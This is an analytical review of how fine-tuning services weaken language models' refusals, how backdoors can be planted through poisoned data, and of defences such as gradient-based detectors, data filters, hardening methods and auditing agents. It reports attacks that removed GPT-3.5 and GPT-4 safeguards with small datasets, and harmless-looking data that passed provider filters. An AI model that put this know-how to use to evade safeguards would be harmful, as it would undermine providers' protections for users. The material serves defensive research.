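| Llama Guard, a version of Llama-2 trained as a detector | 39.6% / 74.4% | 82.5% / 81.3% |
| GPT-4, asked whether the prompt is safe | 83.1% / 47.5% | 97.0% / 87.8% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 14.5% / 81.5% | 43.0% / 87.8% |

Llama-2 flagged far too many prompts when asked directly whether they were harmful, but its gradients separated harmful prompts from harmless ones fairly well. GradSafe, which uses those gradients, needed four examples, compared with about 10,000 for training Llama Guard. GPT-4 did slightly better than GradSafe on XSTest, but more than half of its flags on ToxicChat were wrong.

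Further tests support the explanation that the detector picks up the effects of refusal training. On XSTest, GradSafe's precision (the share of flags that are correct), averaged across all cut-offs, was 0.936 with the chat version of Llama-2 but only 0.574 with the version that had no refusal training. Guessing would score about 0.44, the share of harmful prompts in the set. Replacing "Sure" with "I'm sorry" lowered the 0.936 score only slightly, to 0.914, while the neutral word "I" lowered it to 0.687. The signal therefore seems to depend on an answer that clearly accepts or refuses.

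Xie and colleagues could not build a detector from GPT-4 because they had no access to its gradients. OpenAI could build one, and any provider could screen prompts with an open model before passing them to its closed one. The open model would be the defender's surrogate, and would only have to recognise harmful prompts, not share the closed model's weaknesses.

*SoK*, a review of safeguards against jailbreaks (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), describes two other ways to use gradients. Gradient Cuff measures how steeply a refusal-related loss changes with the prompt, and Token Highlighter finds the words in a prompt that most affect how likely the model is to comply. All of these methods need access to the weights of the model that computes the gradients.

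Two successors to GradSafe change how it compares gradients. *Gradient Co-occurrence Analysis for Detecting Unsafe Prompts in Large Language Models* (2025) compares each prompt with both safe and unsafe references and ignores the sign of the similarity, arguing that the sign can mislead. *Gradient-Controlled Decoding* (2026) computes gradients for both "Sure" and "Sorry", then uses the result to steer the model's answer. GradSafe remains a standard baseline, for example in *SelfGrader* (2026), which detects jailbreaks from token logits instead. Some defences that change how a model trains also use gradients.

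### Results on real conversations

GradSafe's first tests used single prompts. Sheta and Masoudi, working with one of GradSafe's authors, tested it on whole conversations using Llama 3.1 8B. They compared 537 human-written jailbreak conversations with two sets of harmless ones. Their main measure was the chance that the detector scores a random jailbreak higher than a random harmless conversation, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

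The detector scored 0.98 against 183 harmless conversations written by an AI model, but 0.76 against 2,000 real conversations, which the team treated as harmless although a few contained jailbreak text. At the same cut-off, the false-alarm rate was 8.7% on the artificial conversations and 90.9% on the real ones. Real users discuss sensitive subjects, play roles and give odd instructions, while the artificial conversations were mostly short and polite.

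Scoring each message separately and keeping the highest score worked better, at 0.81. With the cut-off set to flag 10% of the real conversations, this version caught 51% of the jailbreaks. If one conversation in 1,000 were a jailbreak, it would catch about 51 of the 100 jailbreaks in 100,000 conversations and raise nearly 10,000 false alarms. A provider could use such a score to decide which conversations to check more carefully, but not to block users automatically.

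The detector also failed to generalise. It did no better than chance on a set of automated attacks spread over several messages. When Qwen2.5-7B replaced Llama, the detector's score on the original jailbreaks fell to between 0.55 and 0.59, even with a reference rebuilt for Qwen. None of the three simple repairs tried, including a reference built from whole conversations, improved on the original method.

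These attacks were not designed to fool GradSafe, and Xie and colleagues acknowledge that publishing the detector could help people design attacks to fool it. A provider could make this harder by keeping its model and reference private, but it would still have to set the cut-off using its own users' conversations.

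## Why does fine-tuning through a provider's service weaken refusals?

Unlike an outside adapter, a fine-tuning service changes the closed model itself, either by updating all its weights or by training a LoRA add-on inside it. Both methods change the probabilities of the model's answers.

Fine-tuning can make compliance the model's usual response, so the limit on selection no longer applies. In a policy brief, Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2024) concluded that fine-tuning services bring the risks of closed models closer to those of open ones.

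### How a few updates can change refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write the loss that fine-tuning minimises as

$$L(\Delta\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log p(a_i \mid s_i, u_i;\ \theta + \Delta\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the original weights and $\Delta\theta$ for the change that training makes to them. Each of the $m$ examples consists of standing instructions $s_i$, a user's message $u_i$ and the target answer $a_i$. The loss falls as the target answers become more likely. It has no term for behaviour that the examples don't cover, so it doesn't penalise a change in the weights that also makes refusals less likely.

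Suppose a model declines to reveal how films end, and the logit for opening with a refusal is 5 higher than the logit for opening with the plot. If these are the only two openings, the model starts with the plot 0.7% of the time. A customer then uploads fine-tuning examples that answer such questions. Because the plot opening is so unlikely, the slope of the loss with respect to its logit is −0.993, close to its limit of −1. Training therefore pushes hardest on the opening that refusal training had suppressed. Once the two logits are equal, the model starts with the plot half the time, and once the plot opening's logit is 2 higher, it starts with the plot 88% of the time.

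Fine-tuning can weaken refusals even for questions that weren't in the uploaded data, because the same weights produce the opening of every answer. Refusal training often acts mainly on the first few words of an answer (shallow safety alignment), so changing those words can undo most of that training.

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured this change in three open models in *GradShield*, a paper about filtering training data. They trained the models on data that included harmful examples and tracked the most likely first token of the answers to harmful requests. At the start, this token was "I", as in "I cannot", for every request in the two Llama models and for about 85% of requests in Qwen2.5-7B. By the end, it was never "I" and almost always "Sure". The switch took 10 to 15 training steps in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and 20 to 25 in the older Llama-2-7B.

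The logit for "Sure" also rose when the harmful training answers opened with different words, so the models were not simply copying an opening. They began to answer a larger share of harmful requests as the logit for "Sure" got closer to the logit for "I".

### Malicious customers

Several groups showed in late 2023 that a customer could remove a model's refusals on purpose. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service and the chat version of Llama-2-7B on their own computers. Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-4 in *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning*. The table also includes a recent result from GradShield, measured without its defence.

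| Study | Model | Harmful examples | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10 | 1.8% | 88.8% |
| | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100 | 1.8% | 91.8% |
| | Llama-2-7B | 10 | 0.3% | 50.0% |
| | Llama-2-7B | 100 | 0.3% | 80.0% |
| Zhan and colleagues | GPT-4 | 340 | 6.8% | 94.9% |
| Hu and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 100, among 1,000 harmless ones | 4% | 98% |

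The rates are not directly comparable between studies. Qi and colleagues used 330 requests and counted only answers that a GPT-4 judge gave the highest harmfulness score. Zhan and colleagues had a person label the answers to 59 requests and also counted partly harmful answers. Hu and colleagues used 100 requests and counted any answer without a standard refusal phrase, which could include nonsense, although a separate judge also rated the answers as very harmful.

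These differences are far too small to explain the increases. Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples cost less than $0.20, and the ten-example run on Llama-2 took five updates. The type of harmful data also matters, since a different collection of 100 harmful examples raised Hu and colleagues' rate from 4% to only 16%.

The fine-tuned GPT-4 also kept its abilities, scoring 81.3% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, compared with 82.0% before fine-tuning. This was true even though a weaker model had written the training answers. Fine-tuning is therefore more useful to an attacker than an outside adapter, because the examples only have to get the model to answer, which it can then do with the abilities it already has.

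OpenAI responded to Zhan and colleagues' findings by filtering some harmful prompts. A month later, *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs* (Pelrine, Taufeeque and colleagues, 2023) reported that the GPT-4 service rejected openly harmful datasets. But one set of 100 harmless examples passed the filter and raised the share of harmful answers from 0.8% to 71.2% on test prompts worded to encourage an answer. The effect depended heavily on the data, since a different set of 1,000 harmless examples raised the rate only to 1.3%.

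These tests show what OpenAI's service allowed in 2023, on models that are now old. Most later research uses open models, where researchers can control the training and examine the model's internals. It is also unclear whether larger models resist these attacks better. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024) found that larger models were more susceptible to harmful training data in most of the model families it tested, but Gemma-2 showed the opposite pattern. A survey by Li and colleagues found that the effect of attacks varied from model to model and did not rise or fall steadily with size.

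### Careless customers

A customer can also weaken refusals without meaning to. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca, a widely used set of general instructions and answers, and the model's rate of harmful answers rose from 5.5% to 31.8%. With Dolly, a similar set, the rate rose from 4.5% to 23.9%. Llama-2-7B's rate rose by 16 percentage points with Alpaca and 12 with Dolly. Training on ten harmful examples raised the rate far more, but an honest customer has no reason to expect ordinary data to raise it at all.

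Newer models have the same weakness. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters on only harmless data, producing 138 versions. In 84 of these, the share of harmful requests answered rose by at least 10 percentage points.

The type of data made a large difference. When seven of the models were fine-tuned with LoRA, Alpaca weakened refusals in all 21 runs, Dolly in 18 of 21, and a set of programming instructions in 15 of 21. Maths problems and medical exam questions did so in only three of 42 runs, all with OLMo-2-13B. Llama-3.1-8B answered a request for help robbing a bank after training on Alpaca, but still refused it after the same amount of training on maths.

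However, a customer can't assume that maths data is safe. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that training Llama-3.1-8B on the same maths problems, GSM8K, substantially weakened its safety. In Cao and colleagues' tests, that model answered at most 1.4% of harmful requests after training on maths or medical questions. Differences in training or testing may explain the disagreement.

Chance also affects how much fine-tuning weakens refusals. When Cao and colleagues repeated a run with a different random seed, which changes details such as the order of the examples, the compliance rate typically moved by about 5 points and once by 26. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) trained a small Llama model on Dolly five times with different seeds. At one stage of training, the five versions fulfilled between 73% and 82% of 440 unsafe requests.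 A customer who retrains a model therefore can't rely on safety tests of the earlier version.

### Why harmless data has this effect

Qi and colleagues suggested two explanations. Training might make the model forget what it had learned about harmful requests, or practice at being helpful might outweigh its training to refuse. Cao and colleagues looked for forgetting by training a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal numbers and scores how harmful a request is. They trained it on each original model and applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. To measure how well the probe separated harmful requests from harmless ones, they used

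$$d' = \frac{\mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}}{s}$$

where each $\mu$ is the average score for one kind of request and $s$ is the spread of scores within each kind. Dividing the fine-tuned model's $d'$ by the original model's gives the share of the separation that survived.

At the last token of the request, all 138 versions kept at least 97% of the separation between harmful and harmless requests. A few formatting tokens later, just before the answer begins, the versions with weakened refusals kept a median of 38%, compared with 87% for the others. The harmful requests had moved towards the harmless ones, and those that the model went on to answer had moved furthest.

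This is good evidence against forgetting, but some of the distinction may fade. On harmful requests from other collections, the versions with weakened refusals kept a median of 84% of the separation at the end of the request. A probe also shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, reached a similar conclusion by following the scores for refusing and complying words through a model's layers. In a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, the score for refusing still rose towards the output, but the score for complying rose earlier and went higher. Ten examples of refusals were enough to bring the rate of harmful answers back to zero after a short fine-tuning run, which suggests that the model had not lost the underlying knowledge.

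They also copied the final layer's internal state from the safe model into the fine-tuned one, which restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusing. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because after the final layer the model only converts that state into token scores, so copying the state was almost bound to copy the preference too.

Their other results show how much the training method matters:

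| Llama-3.1-8B | Harmful requests answered | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.2% | 68.6% |
| All weights, 100 Alpaca examples | 75.4% | 55.0% |
| All weights, 5,000 examples | 71.2% | 28.0% |
| LoRA, 100 examples | 2.4% | 68.2% |
| LoRA, 5,000 examples | 44.8% | 65.3% |

Guessing would score about 25% on MMLU, so training all the weights on 5,000 examples ruined the model, and any customer would notice. The last row is more worrying. That model lost little general ability, so it could pass a customer's usual quality checks, but it answered nearly half of the harmful requests. Under the same LoRA training, the share of harmful requests that Qwen2.5-7B answered rose only from 7.3% to 9.1%.

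The content of the training examples seems to matter more than training itself. Fraser and colleagues replaced the answers in the Alpaca and Dolly datasets with ones the small Llama model had written itself. Training the model on these did far less damage than training it on the originals, and one round of training on its own answers to Dolly's questions even made it slightly safer.

The training loss helps explain why fine-tuning weakens refusals. Suppose a model gives "blue" a probability of 67% and is trained on words sampled from its own probabilities. "Blue" is the target 67% of the time, and the slope of the loss with respect to its logit is then −0.33. The other 33% of the time, the slope is +0.67. These slopes average out to zero, so training a model on its own answers tends to change it little. Training on answers in an unfamiliar style changes it much more, and those changes can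 also affect refusals.

### Poisoned data

An honest customer may also train on data that someone else has tampered with. The attacker usually wants to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger phrase. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) studied how many poisoned examples a backdoor requires.

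Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor models of every size they tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, though 100 were too few. They trained the models from scratch, and the backdoor made them write gibberish after a trigger. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Earlier research had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large datasets hard to poison.

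They found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to answer harmful requests only when the trigger was present, and repeated some of the tests on GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service. The number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the backdoor worked, and more clean data made little difference. Without the trigger, Llama still refused harmful requests, so a customer who ran an ordinary safety test would find nothing wrong.

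It is less certain whether attackers could place such examples in a real customer's data. Souly and colleagues mention that they might do so through outside contractors who write training data, but say that researchers have done less work on how practical this is than on how practical it is to plant text on the public web. Pelrine and colleagues point to companies that train on their users' conversations. In one of their tests, 15 hostile examples about a politician, less than 1% of the dataset, made GPT-4 strongly negative about that person. They note that such a small share could also get into a dataset by accident.

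Harmful examples without a trigger are easier to notice because they affect ordinary answers. In *Surgery* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a model fine-tuned on 1,000 examples with no defence gave harmful answers to 27.6% of malicious requests when a tenth of the examples were harmful, and to 15.1% when all of them were clean. The harmful examples therefore accounted for less than half of the 27.6%.

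### Why checking each example is not enough

Screening uploaded examples one at a time and removing the harmful ones is an obvious precaution, but it has a basic limit because a dataset can enable misuse even if every item in it is harmless. *Fundamental limitations in defending LLM finetuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor et al., February 2025), a study by the UK AI Security Institute and co-authors, showed this.

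The selection of training examples can introduce a bias that no single example contains. If all the favourable reviews in a set of 500 honest restaurant reviews happen to be about the same chain, a model trained on the set may learn to recommend that chain, but a checker who reads the reviews one by one will find nothing to object to. Harm can also depend on how the model is used later. The same model, trained on the same data, could harmlessly write warm praise for the chain's marketing department, but it would be deceptive for someone to post that praise as customers' reviews.

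Careless fine-tuning also weakens refusals, with no attacker involved. Each example in the Alpaca dataset is an ordinary request with a helpful answer, and the damage to refusals comes from training on many of them together. Guo and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients were least similar to those of harmful data. The model still answered 52.7% of harmful requests, compared with 76.2% after training on 100 random examples.

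## How can a provider make its fine-tuning service safer?

A provider that fine-tunes its closed model for customers can screen the data or harden the model before training, change how each example is used during training, and test or repair the resulting model before the customer can use it.

Hu and colleagues compared their defence, GradShield, with defences from other stages. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on 1,000 harmless examples of summarising conversations, mixed with 100 examples from one of three collections. One collection contained direct answers to harmful requests, one contained toxic conversations, and one contained examples that looked harmless but weakened refusals. The table gives the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful test requests that the trained model answered.

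| Defence | When it acts | Direct harmful answers | Toxic conversations | Harmless-looking examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 98% | 16% | 75% |
| OpenAI's moderation filter | Before training | 75% | 21% | 29% |
| Llama Guard filter | Before training | 7% | 11% | 53% |
| Safety examples mixed in | During training | 93% | 0% | 8% |
| GradShield | During training | 1% | 6% | 1% |
| Safe LoRA | After training | 99% | 18% | 62% |

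None of these defences made the model much worse at the customer's task. Training raised the summarising score from 0.34 to between 0.51 and 0.54, with or without a defence. The last column gives averages of five runs, and some results varied widely between runs.

### Screening the data

Microsoft automatically checks training data when a customer imports it. If the check finds harmful content above a set severity, the job fails. Microsoft then tells the customer which categories of content caused the failure and does not charge for the job.

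In the table, Llama Guard removed most of the direct harmful answers, while the moderation filter let enough through to make the model unsafe. Both missed many of the harmless-looking examples. With the moderation filter and the same direct harmful answers, the attack success rate was 52% when the customer's other data were maths problems and 98% when they were easy science questions. A dataset can enable misuse even if every item in it is harmless, so filtering examples one at a time cannot be enough.

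Screening also delays honest customers. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one customer reported that the service had rejected a clean file as unsafe without explanation. Another complained that a dataset was blocked a month after they had prepared it. These are the customers' own accounts, and data that looks harmless can be harmful, so some of the rejections may have been justified.

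### Hardening the model

A provider can prepare the model so that harmful examples have less effect on it, instead of trying to detect them. *Antibody* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) adds a stage for this to the safety training done before any customer fine-tunes the model.

Their starting point is the harmful loss, $L_{\text{harm}}$, which is the training loss on examples that comply with harmful requests. It is high in a model that refuses well, because the model finds those answers unlikely. Harmful fine-tuning lowers it. The team measures how far it could fall after a small change to the weights:

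$$L_{\text{sharp}}(\theta) = L_{\text{harm}}(\theta) - \min_{\|\phi-\theta\|\le\rho} L_{\text{harm}}(\phi)$$

$\theta$ stands for the current weights and $\phi$ for any weights within a distance $\rho$ of them. Suppose two models both have a harmful loss of 8. If the best change within distance $\rho$ would lower the loss to 5 in the first model but only to 7.9 in the second, their sharpness is 3 and 0.1. The second model is in a flat region, where harmful examples produce small gradients and training on them changes the weights very little.

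Flatness alone would not make a model safe, because a model that already answers every harmful request can also sit in a flat region. The hardening therefore combines two gradients, and each step moves the weights against

$$\nabla L_{\text{align}} + \lambda_t \nabla L_{\text{sharp}}, \qquad \lambda_t = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{a_t - \nabla L_{\text{sharp}}\cdot\nabla L_{\text{align}}}{\|\nabla L_{\text{sharp}}\|^2}\right\}$$

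$L_{\text{align}}$ is the loss on examples of refusals, and $a_t$ is the minimum progress towards flatness that the step must make. For example, $\lambda_t$ is 0.2 when $a_t$ is 0.5, the dot product of the two gradients is 0.3, and the sharpness gradient has a length of 1. If the dot product were 0.6, ordinary refusal training would make enough progress by itself, and $\lambda_t$ would be zero.

To test this, the researchers safety-trained Llama-2-7B themselves, then fine-tuned it on 1,000 examples, a fifth of them harmful and the rest maths problems from GSM8K. They used a separate moderation model to judge its answers to 699 malicious prompts. Flattening alone cut the share of harmful answers from 23.9% to 13.0%, while maths accuracy rose from 10.9% to 16.0%.

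Other ways of hardening a model gave mixed results. Booster, a 2025 method, amounts to the same update with a fixed $\lambda$. Averaged over four customer tasks, Booster lowered the share of harmful answers from 33.6% to 19.0%. Vaccine, a 2024 method that teaches refusals while disturbing the model's internal numbers, raised the share to 40.9%.

### Giving harmful examples less weight

Even small harmful gradients add up over a long job. Antibody's second stage therefore changes how much each example counts during the customer's training. For every example in a batch, the software compares the probability of the customer's target answer $y_i$ with that of a stock refusal $y_r$, and turns the results into weights:

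$$r_i = \log\frac{\pi(y_i|x_i)}{\pi(y_r|x_i)}, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{r_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/\tau}}$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how much the weights differ. A model that is good at refusing harmful requests assigns a higher probability to a refusal than to a harmful answer, so harmful examples get low scores and low weights.

Take a model that declines to reveal how films end, and a batch of three maths problems and one example that gives away an ending. To keep the sums simple, treat each answer as a single choice between the target and a refusal, with $\tau$ equal to 1. The model strongly prefers solving the maths problems to refusing them, and prefers refusing to reveal the ending:

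| Example | Score $r$ | Ordinary weight | Antibody's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each maths problem | 2 | 0.25 | 0.331 |
| The film's ending | −2 | 0.25 | 0.006 |

With a logit of −2 for revealing the ending, the model would reveal it 12% of the time, so the slope of the loss with respect to that logit is −0.88. In an ordinary batch, this slope contributes 0.25 × −0.88 = −0.22 to the update. With the new weight, it contributes −0.005, about 41 times less.

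The protection depends on the model continuing to prefer the refusal. If the model drifted until both choices were equally likely, the film example's weight would rise to 0.043. If the score reached 2, the weight would be back at 0.25 and the defence would be gone. To delay this, the hardening stage includes one more loss, which trains the model to still refuse after a simulated harmful training step.

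In the maths test, weighting the examples cut the share of harmful answers from 13.0% to 4.4%, and the extra loss cut it to 1.2%. Weighting cost some maths accuracy, which fell from 16.0% to 13.8% and recovered to 15.1% in the full method. These were the results for all four customer tasks:

| Customer's task | Harmful answers, no defence | Harmful answers, Antibody | Task score, no defence | Task score, Antibody |
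|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 36.3% | 1.5% | 92.7% | 93.6% |
| Topics of news articles | 34.6% | 1.2% | 85.4% | 87.3% |
| Maths problems | 23.9% | 1.2% | 10.9% | 15.1% |
| General instructions | 39.5% | 24.2% | 61.4% | 58.1% |

The result on general instructions is weaker than the 7.0% average suggests. Nguyen and colleagues argue that training on a customer's harmless examples doesn't weaken refusals because those examples have little in common with harmful requests. That is plausible for maths but much less so for general instructions, which cover all kinds of requests. The general-instructions job also made five times as many passes through the data. The weakness matters because general instructions are the kind of harmless data that most often weakens refusals by accident.

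On maths, Antibody worked about equally well whether 5% or 25% of the examples were harmful, and it kept the share of harmful answers below 1% on Qwen-2-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Antibody probably also weakens some legitimate training, which these tests don't measure. It gives less weight to any example the model is more likely to refuse than answer, so a model that a poison-control centre trained on its own advice might learn little from it.

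### Filtering by gradient

GradShield removes examples instead of giving them less weight. It relies on the finding that the first token of an answer tends to switch from "I" to "Sure" as refusals weaken. The software takes the difference between those two logits on a harmful test prompt as a safety score $S$, and rates each training example $x$ by

$$h(x) = \nabla L(x)\cdot\nabla S$$

where $L$ is the training loss. (The full version also allows for the adjustments that the training software makes to each gradient.) In a model with two weights, suppose the gradient of $S$ is (2, 0). A harmful example with a loss gradient of (0.5, 0.1) gets a rating of 1.0, and a recipe with a gradient of (−0.1, 0.9) gets −0.2. Training moves against the loss gradient, so a step on the harmful example would lower the safety score and a step on the recipe would raise it slightly.

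Hu and colleagues prove that, for small training steps, the average of such ratings over training approximates how much safer the model would be without the rated example. Measuring this directly would take a separate training run for every example. They use only the original model and a single test prompt, which worked well in their experiments.

The procedure has four steps:

1. The provider trains the model on the whole dataset and tests its safety. If it passes, the job is finished.
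2. If it fails, the software rates every example and uses the spread of the ratings to choose a cut-off.
3. The provider trains the original model again without the examples above the cut-off, then tests safety and performance on the customer's task.
4. If either test fails, the software moves the cut-off and tries again. After a set number of attempts, the provider rejects the job.

GradShield had the lowest attack success rate in two of the three columns of the opening comparison, and was the only defence to stay below 10% in all three. It did about as well with four other customer tasks, cutting the rate from 96–99% to at most 5%. Task scores changed by no more than four points. When half the training examples were harmful, one round of filtering left the attack success rate at 26% and a second reduced it to 1%. When 90% were harmful, the rate was still 25% after two rounds.

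A benign dataset that passes the first safety test requires almost no extra work. For datasets that fail, Hu and colleagues estimate the overhead at 25% of a job with four passes through the data, because rating the examples takes about as long as one pass. That estimate leaves out the second training run, which would bring the total for a contaminated job to about nine passes instead of four.

The method also relies on a safety test that reveals the harm, and the researchers did not study attacks that hide the harm from that test. They tested the method only on data with a distinct harmful portion. It may work less well on a dataset like Alpaca, where many ordinary examples together cause the damage.

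### Using attention patterns

*Surgery*, by Liu and colleagues, adds a penalty to the training loss without changing the training data. It works on attention heads, the parts of a language model that set how much each token draws on the others. Many heads direct a large share of their attention to one token, usually the first, even when that token carries little meaning. Researchers call this token an attention sink.

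For each head $h$, the software measures the average attention that the other tokens pay to the sink, $\alpha_h$. It does this on harmful requests with harmful answers and on harmful requests with refusals, and takes the difference:

$$d_h = \alpha_h(\text{harmful}) - \alpha_h(\text{refusal})$$

The training loss then becomes

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \frac{\lambda}{|H|}\sum_{h\in H}\max(0, d_h)$$

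where $H$ is the set of heads and $\lambda$ the strength of the penalty. A head with an average of 0.7 on harmful answers and 0.6 on refusals adds 0.1 to the sum. A head with 0.5 and 0.6 adds nothing. Training therefore pushes every head towards paying the sink at least as much attention in refusals as in harmful answers.

The team fine-tuned three open models on 1,000 examples, a tenth of them harmful and the rest maths problems:

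| Model | Harmful answers, no defence | Harmful answers, *Surgery* | Maths accuracy, no defence | Maths accuracy, *Surgery* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 27.6% | 8.9% | 64.7% | 68.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27.3% | 8.2% | 77.0% | 77.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 27.3% | 11.3% | 90.7% | 89.7% |

Training took about a quarter longer. The penalty also helped when the customer's data contained nothing harmful, cutting the share of Llama's answers that were harmful from 15.1% to 5.5%. It is therefore one of the few defences here with direct evidence that it protects careless customers as well as stopping malicious ones.

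It is less clear why the method works. When the team raised the share of harmful data from zero to a half under another defence, the number of heads with a positive $d_h$ rose only from 553 to 580, out of 1,024. The team also switched heads off to see which ones contribute to harmful answers. The paper concludes that switching off heads with a positive $d_h$ reduces harm, but a sentence describing the results states the opposite. Harmful answers did fall whichever is right, but the explanation needs better evidence.

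*Surgery* also depends on sensible training settings. At a much higher learning rate, 23.3% of answers were harmful even with the defence, and maths accuracy fell to 6.2%. Accuracy also collapsed without the defence, so few customers would want a model trained this way.

### Mixing in safety examples

An older and simpler approach is to add examples of refusals to the customer's data. Bianchi and colleagues (2023) found in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* that safety examples equal to about 3% of the training data made LLaMA models substantially safer. Adding too many made the models refuse harmless requests that resembled harmful ones.

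In Hu and colleagues' comparison, safety examples removed nearly all the damage from toxic conversations and harmless-looking examples, but lowered the attack success rate only from 98% to 93% when the model was trained on direct harmful answers. The refusals and the harmful answers train the model in opposite directions on similar requests, and in this case the harmful answers had the stronger effect.

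Lisa, a 2024 method, alternates between training on the customer's data and on safety examples, and penalises large changes to the weights. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, it cut the average share of harmful answers from 33.6% to 15.3%, but lowered the average task score from 62.6% to 61.0%. On general instructions, it left 11.4% of answers harmful, less than half Antibody's figure. Liu and colleagues found that it more than doubled the training time.

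### Testing the finished model

OpenAI runs a safety test after every completed fine-tuning job, according to *Supervised fine-tuning*, its guide for customers. The test covers 13 categories, including hateful content, advice on illegal acts and instructions for self-harm. If too many of the model's answers in a category fail, OpenAI blocks deployment and tells the customer which categories the model failed. Microsoft also tests each tuned model for harmful answers before the customer can deploy it.

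Such a test measures the finished model, so it can catch accidental damage that inspecting the data would miss. But the results can be unstable. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, another forum thread, a customer training a model to plan data analyses reported that a dataset that had passed earlier later failed with the same settings. Someone replied that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent this.

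Some fine-tuned models give harmful answers only when a request takes a particular form, so ordinary questioning can miss them. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, therefore tried a more flexible check, in which an AI agent built on Claude Sonnet 4 received the training data, the tuned model and the original model. The agent could read examples, request a summary of the whole dataset, question both models, write code, and adapt a standard test of 330 harmful requests to whatever it had noticed in the data. It then rated the fine-tuning job's risk from 0 to 10.

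The team tested the agent on 13 models tuned through OpenAI's service. Eight came from known attacks that got past the existing checks, and five came from benign datasets. The agent audited each model 20 times with each set of tools. The table shows the share of audits of malicious models that it flagged, at cut-offs that allowed no false alarms or false alarms in 1% of the benign audits:

| What the agent could use | No false alarms | 1% false alarms |
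|---|---|---|
| The standard safety test | 0.6% | 19.4% |
| The training data | 18.1% | 23.1% |
| The data and both models | 5.6% | 20.3% |
| The data, both models and an adaptable safety test | 45.3% | 47.7% |
| All tools | 6.2% | 56.2% |
| The data and both models, in ten audits with a final review | 49.4% | 50.7% |

Letting the agent adapt the safety test made a large difference, because it could then use patterns in the data to decide how to question the model. With all the tools, it caught each of the eight attacks at least some of the time.

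The 56.2% detection rate depends heavily on a single audit, though. The test had only 100 benign audits, so a 1% false-alarm rate means one false alarm, and ruling it out cut detection to 6.2%. The ten-audit version is more convincing because its results hardly changed between the two cut-offs. Even with 56.2% detection and a 1% false-alarm rate, only about a third of the agent's flags would be correct if one job in 100 were malicious.

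Some of the false alarms were arguably correct. A model the team had tuned on Kashmiri text sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, and tuning on Alpaca can weaken refusals too. A provider would have to decide whether to block a customer who had weakened a model's refusals by accident. Egler and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could still often evade the agent, and that it needs to become cheaper. A stronger model might make a better auditor. Given the data and both models, an agent built on OpenAI's o3 caught 16.6% of the malicious models at a 1% false alarm rate, compared with 20.3% for the one built on Claude.

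### Repairing the model

A provider can try to restore the refusals of a model that fails a safety test instead of rejecting it. Safe LoRA projects the changes from fine-tuning onto directions in weight space that it treats as safe. Other methods prune the weights that seem to cause harm, or merge the tuned model with a safer one. Repair is attractive because it works regardless of how the customer's training went.

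Safe LoRA did badly in Hu and colleagues' comparison. It made no useful difference after training on direct harmful answers or toxic conversations, and although it averaged 62% on harmless-looking examples, the runs varied widely. Briefly training the model on refusals may be a better repair, since it worked for Guo and colleagues after brief fine-tuning. A provider would still need to repeat its tests afterwards, because a repair that fixes ordinary answers could leave a hidden trigger in place.

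### How far the results carry over

Except for the audits, these tests used open models with at most 14 billion parameters. Commercial closed models are far larger and have had much more elaborate safety training, which a hardening stage would have to leave intact. The attacks were also fixed in advance. Antibody and *Surgery* each used versions of the same public collection, BeaverTails, for the harmful examples in both the defence and the attack, so each defence had been trained on the kind of data used to attack it. *Surgery* kept most of its advantage on two other sets of harmful test requests, but the attack's training data stayed the same.

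In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when an attacker keeps training a model. They surveyed 15 defences, nearly all of which harden a model before its release, and tested six of them on four open models at three learning rates. The attacker made three passes through 9,000 harmful examples. The model ended more harmful than it started in all 72 runs, by an average of 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, all six defended models ended within 0.013 of the undefended one.

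They argue that this happens because each defence is designed for a limited attacker. Hardening a model within a distance $\rho$ of its current weights guarantees nothing beyond that distance. If the flat region extends a distance of 1 and every training step moves the weights 0.05 in the same direction, the model leaves the region after 20 steps. However, one defence kept harmfulness low throughout on one model, and in several runs the attack also damaged the model's general abilities, which would make the model less useful to the attacker.

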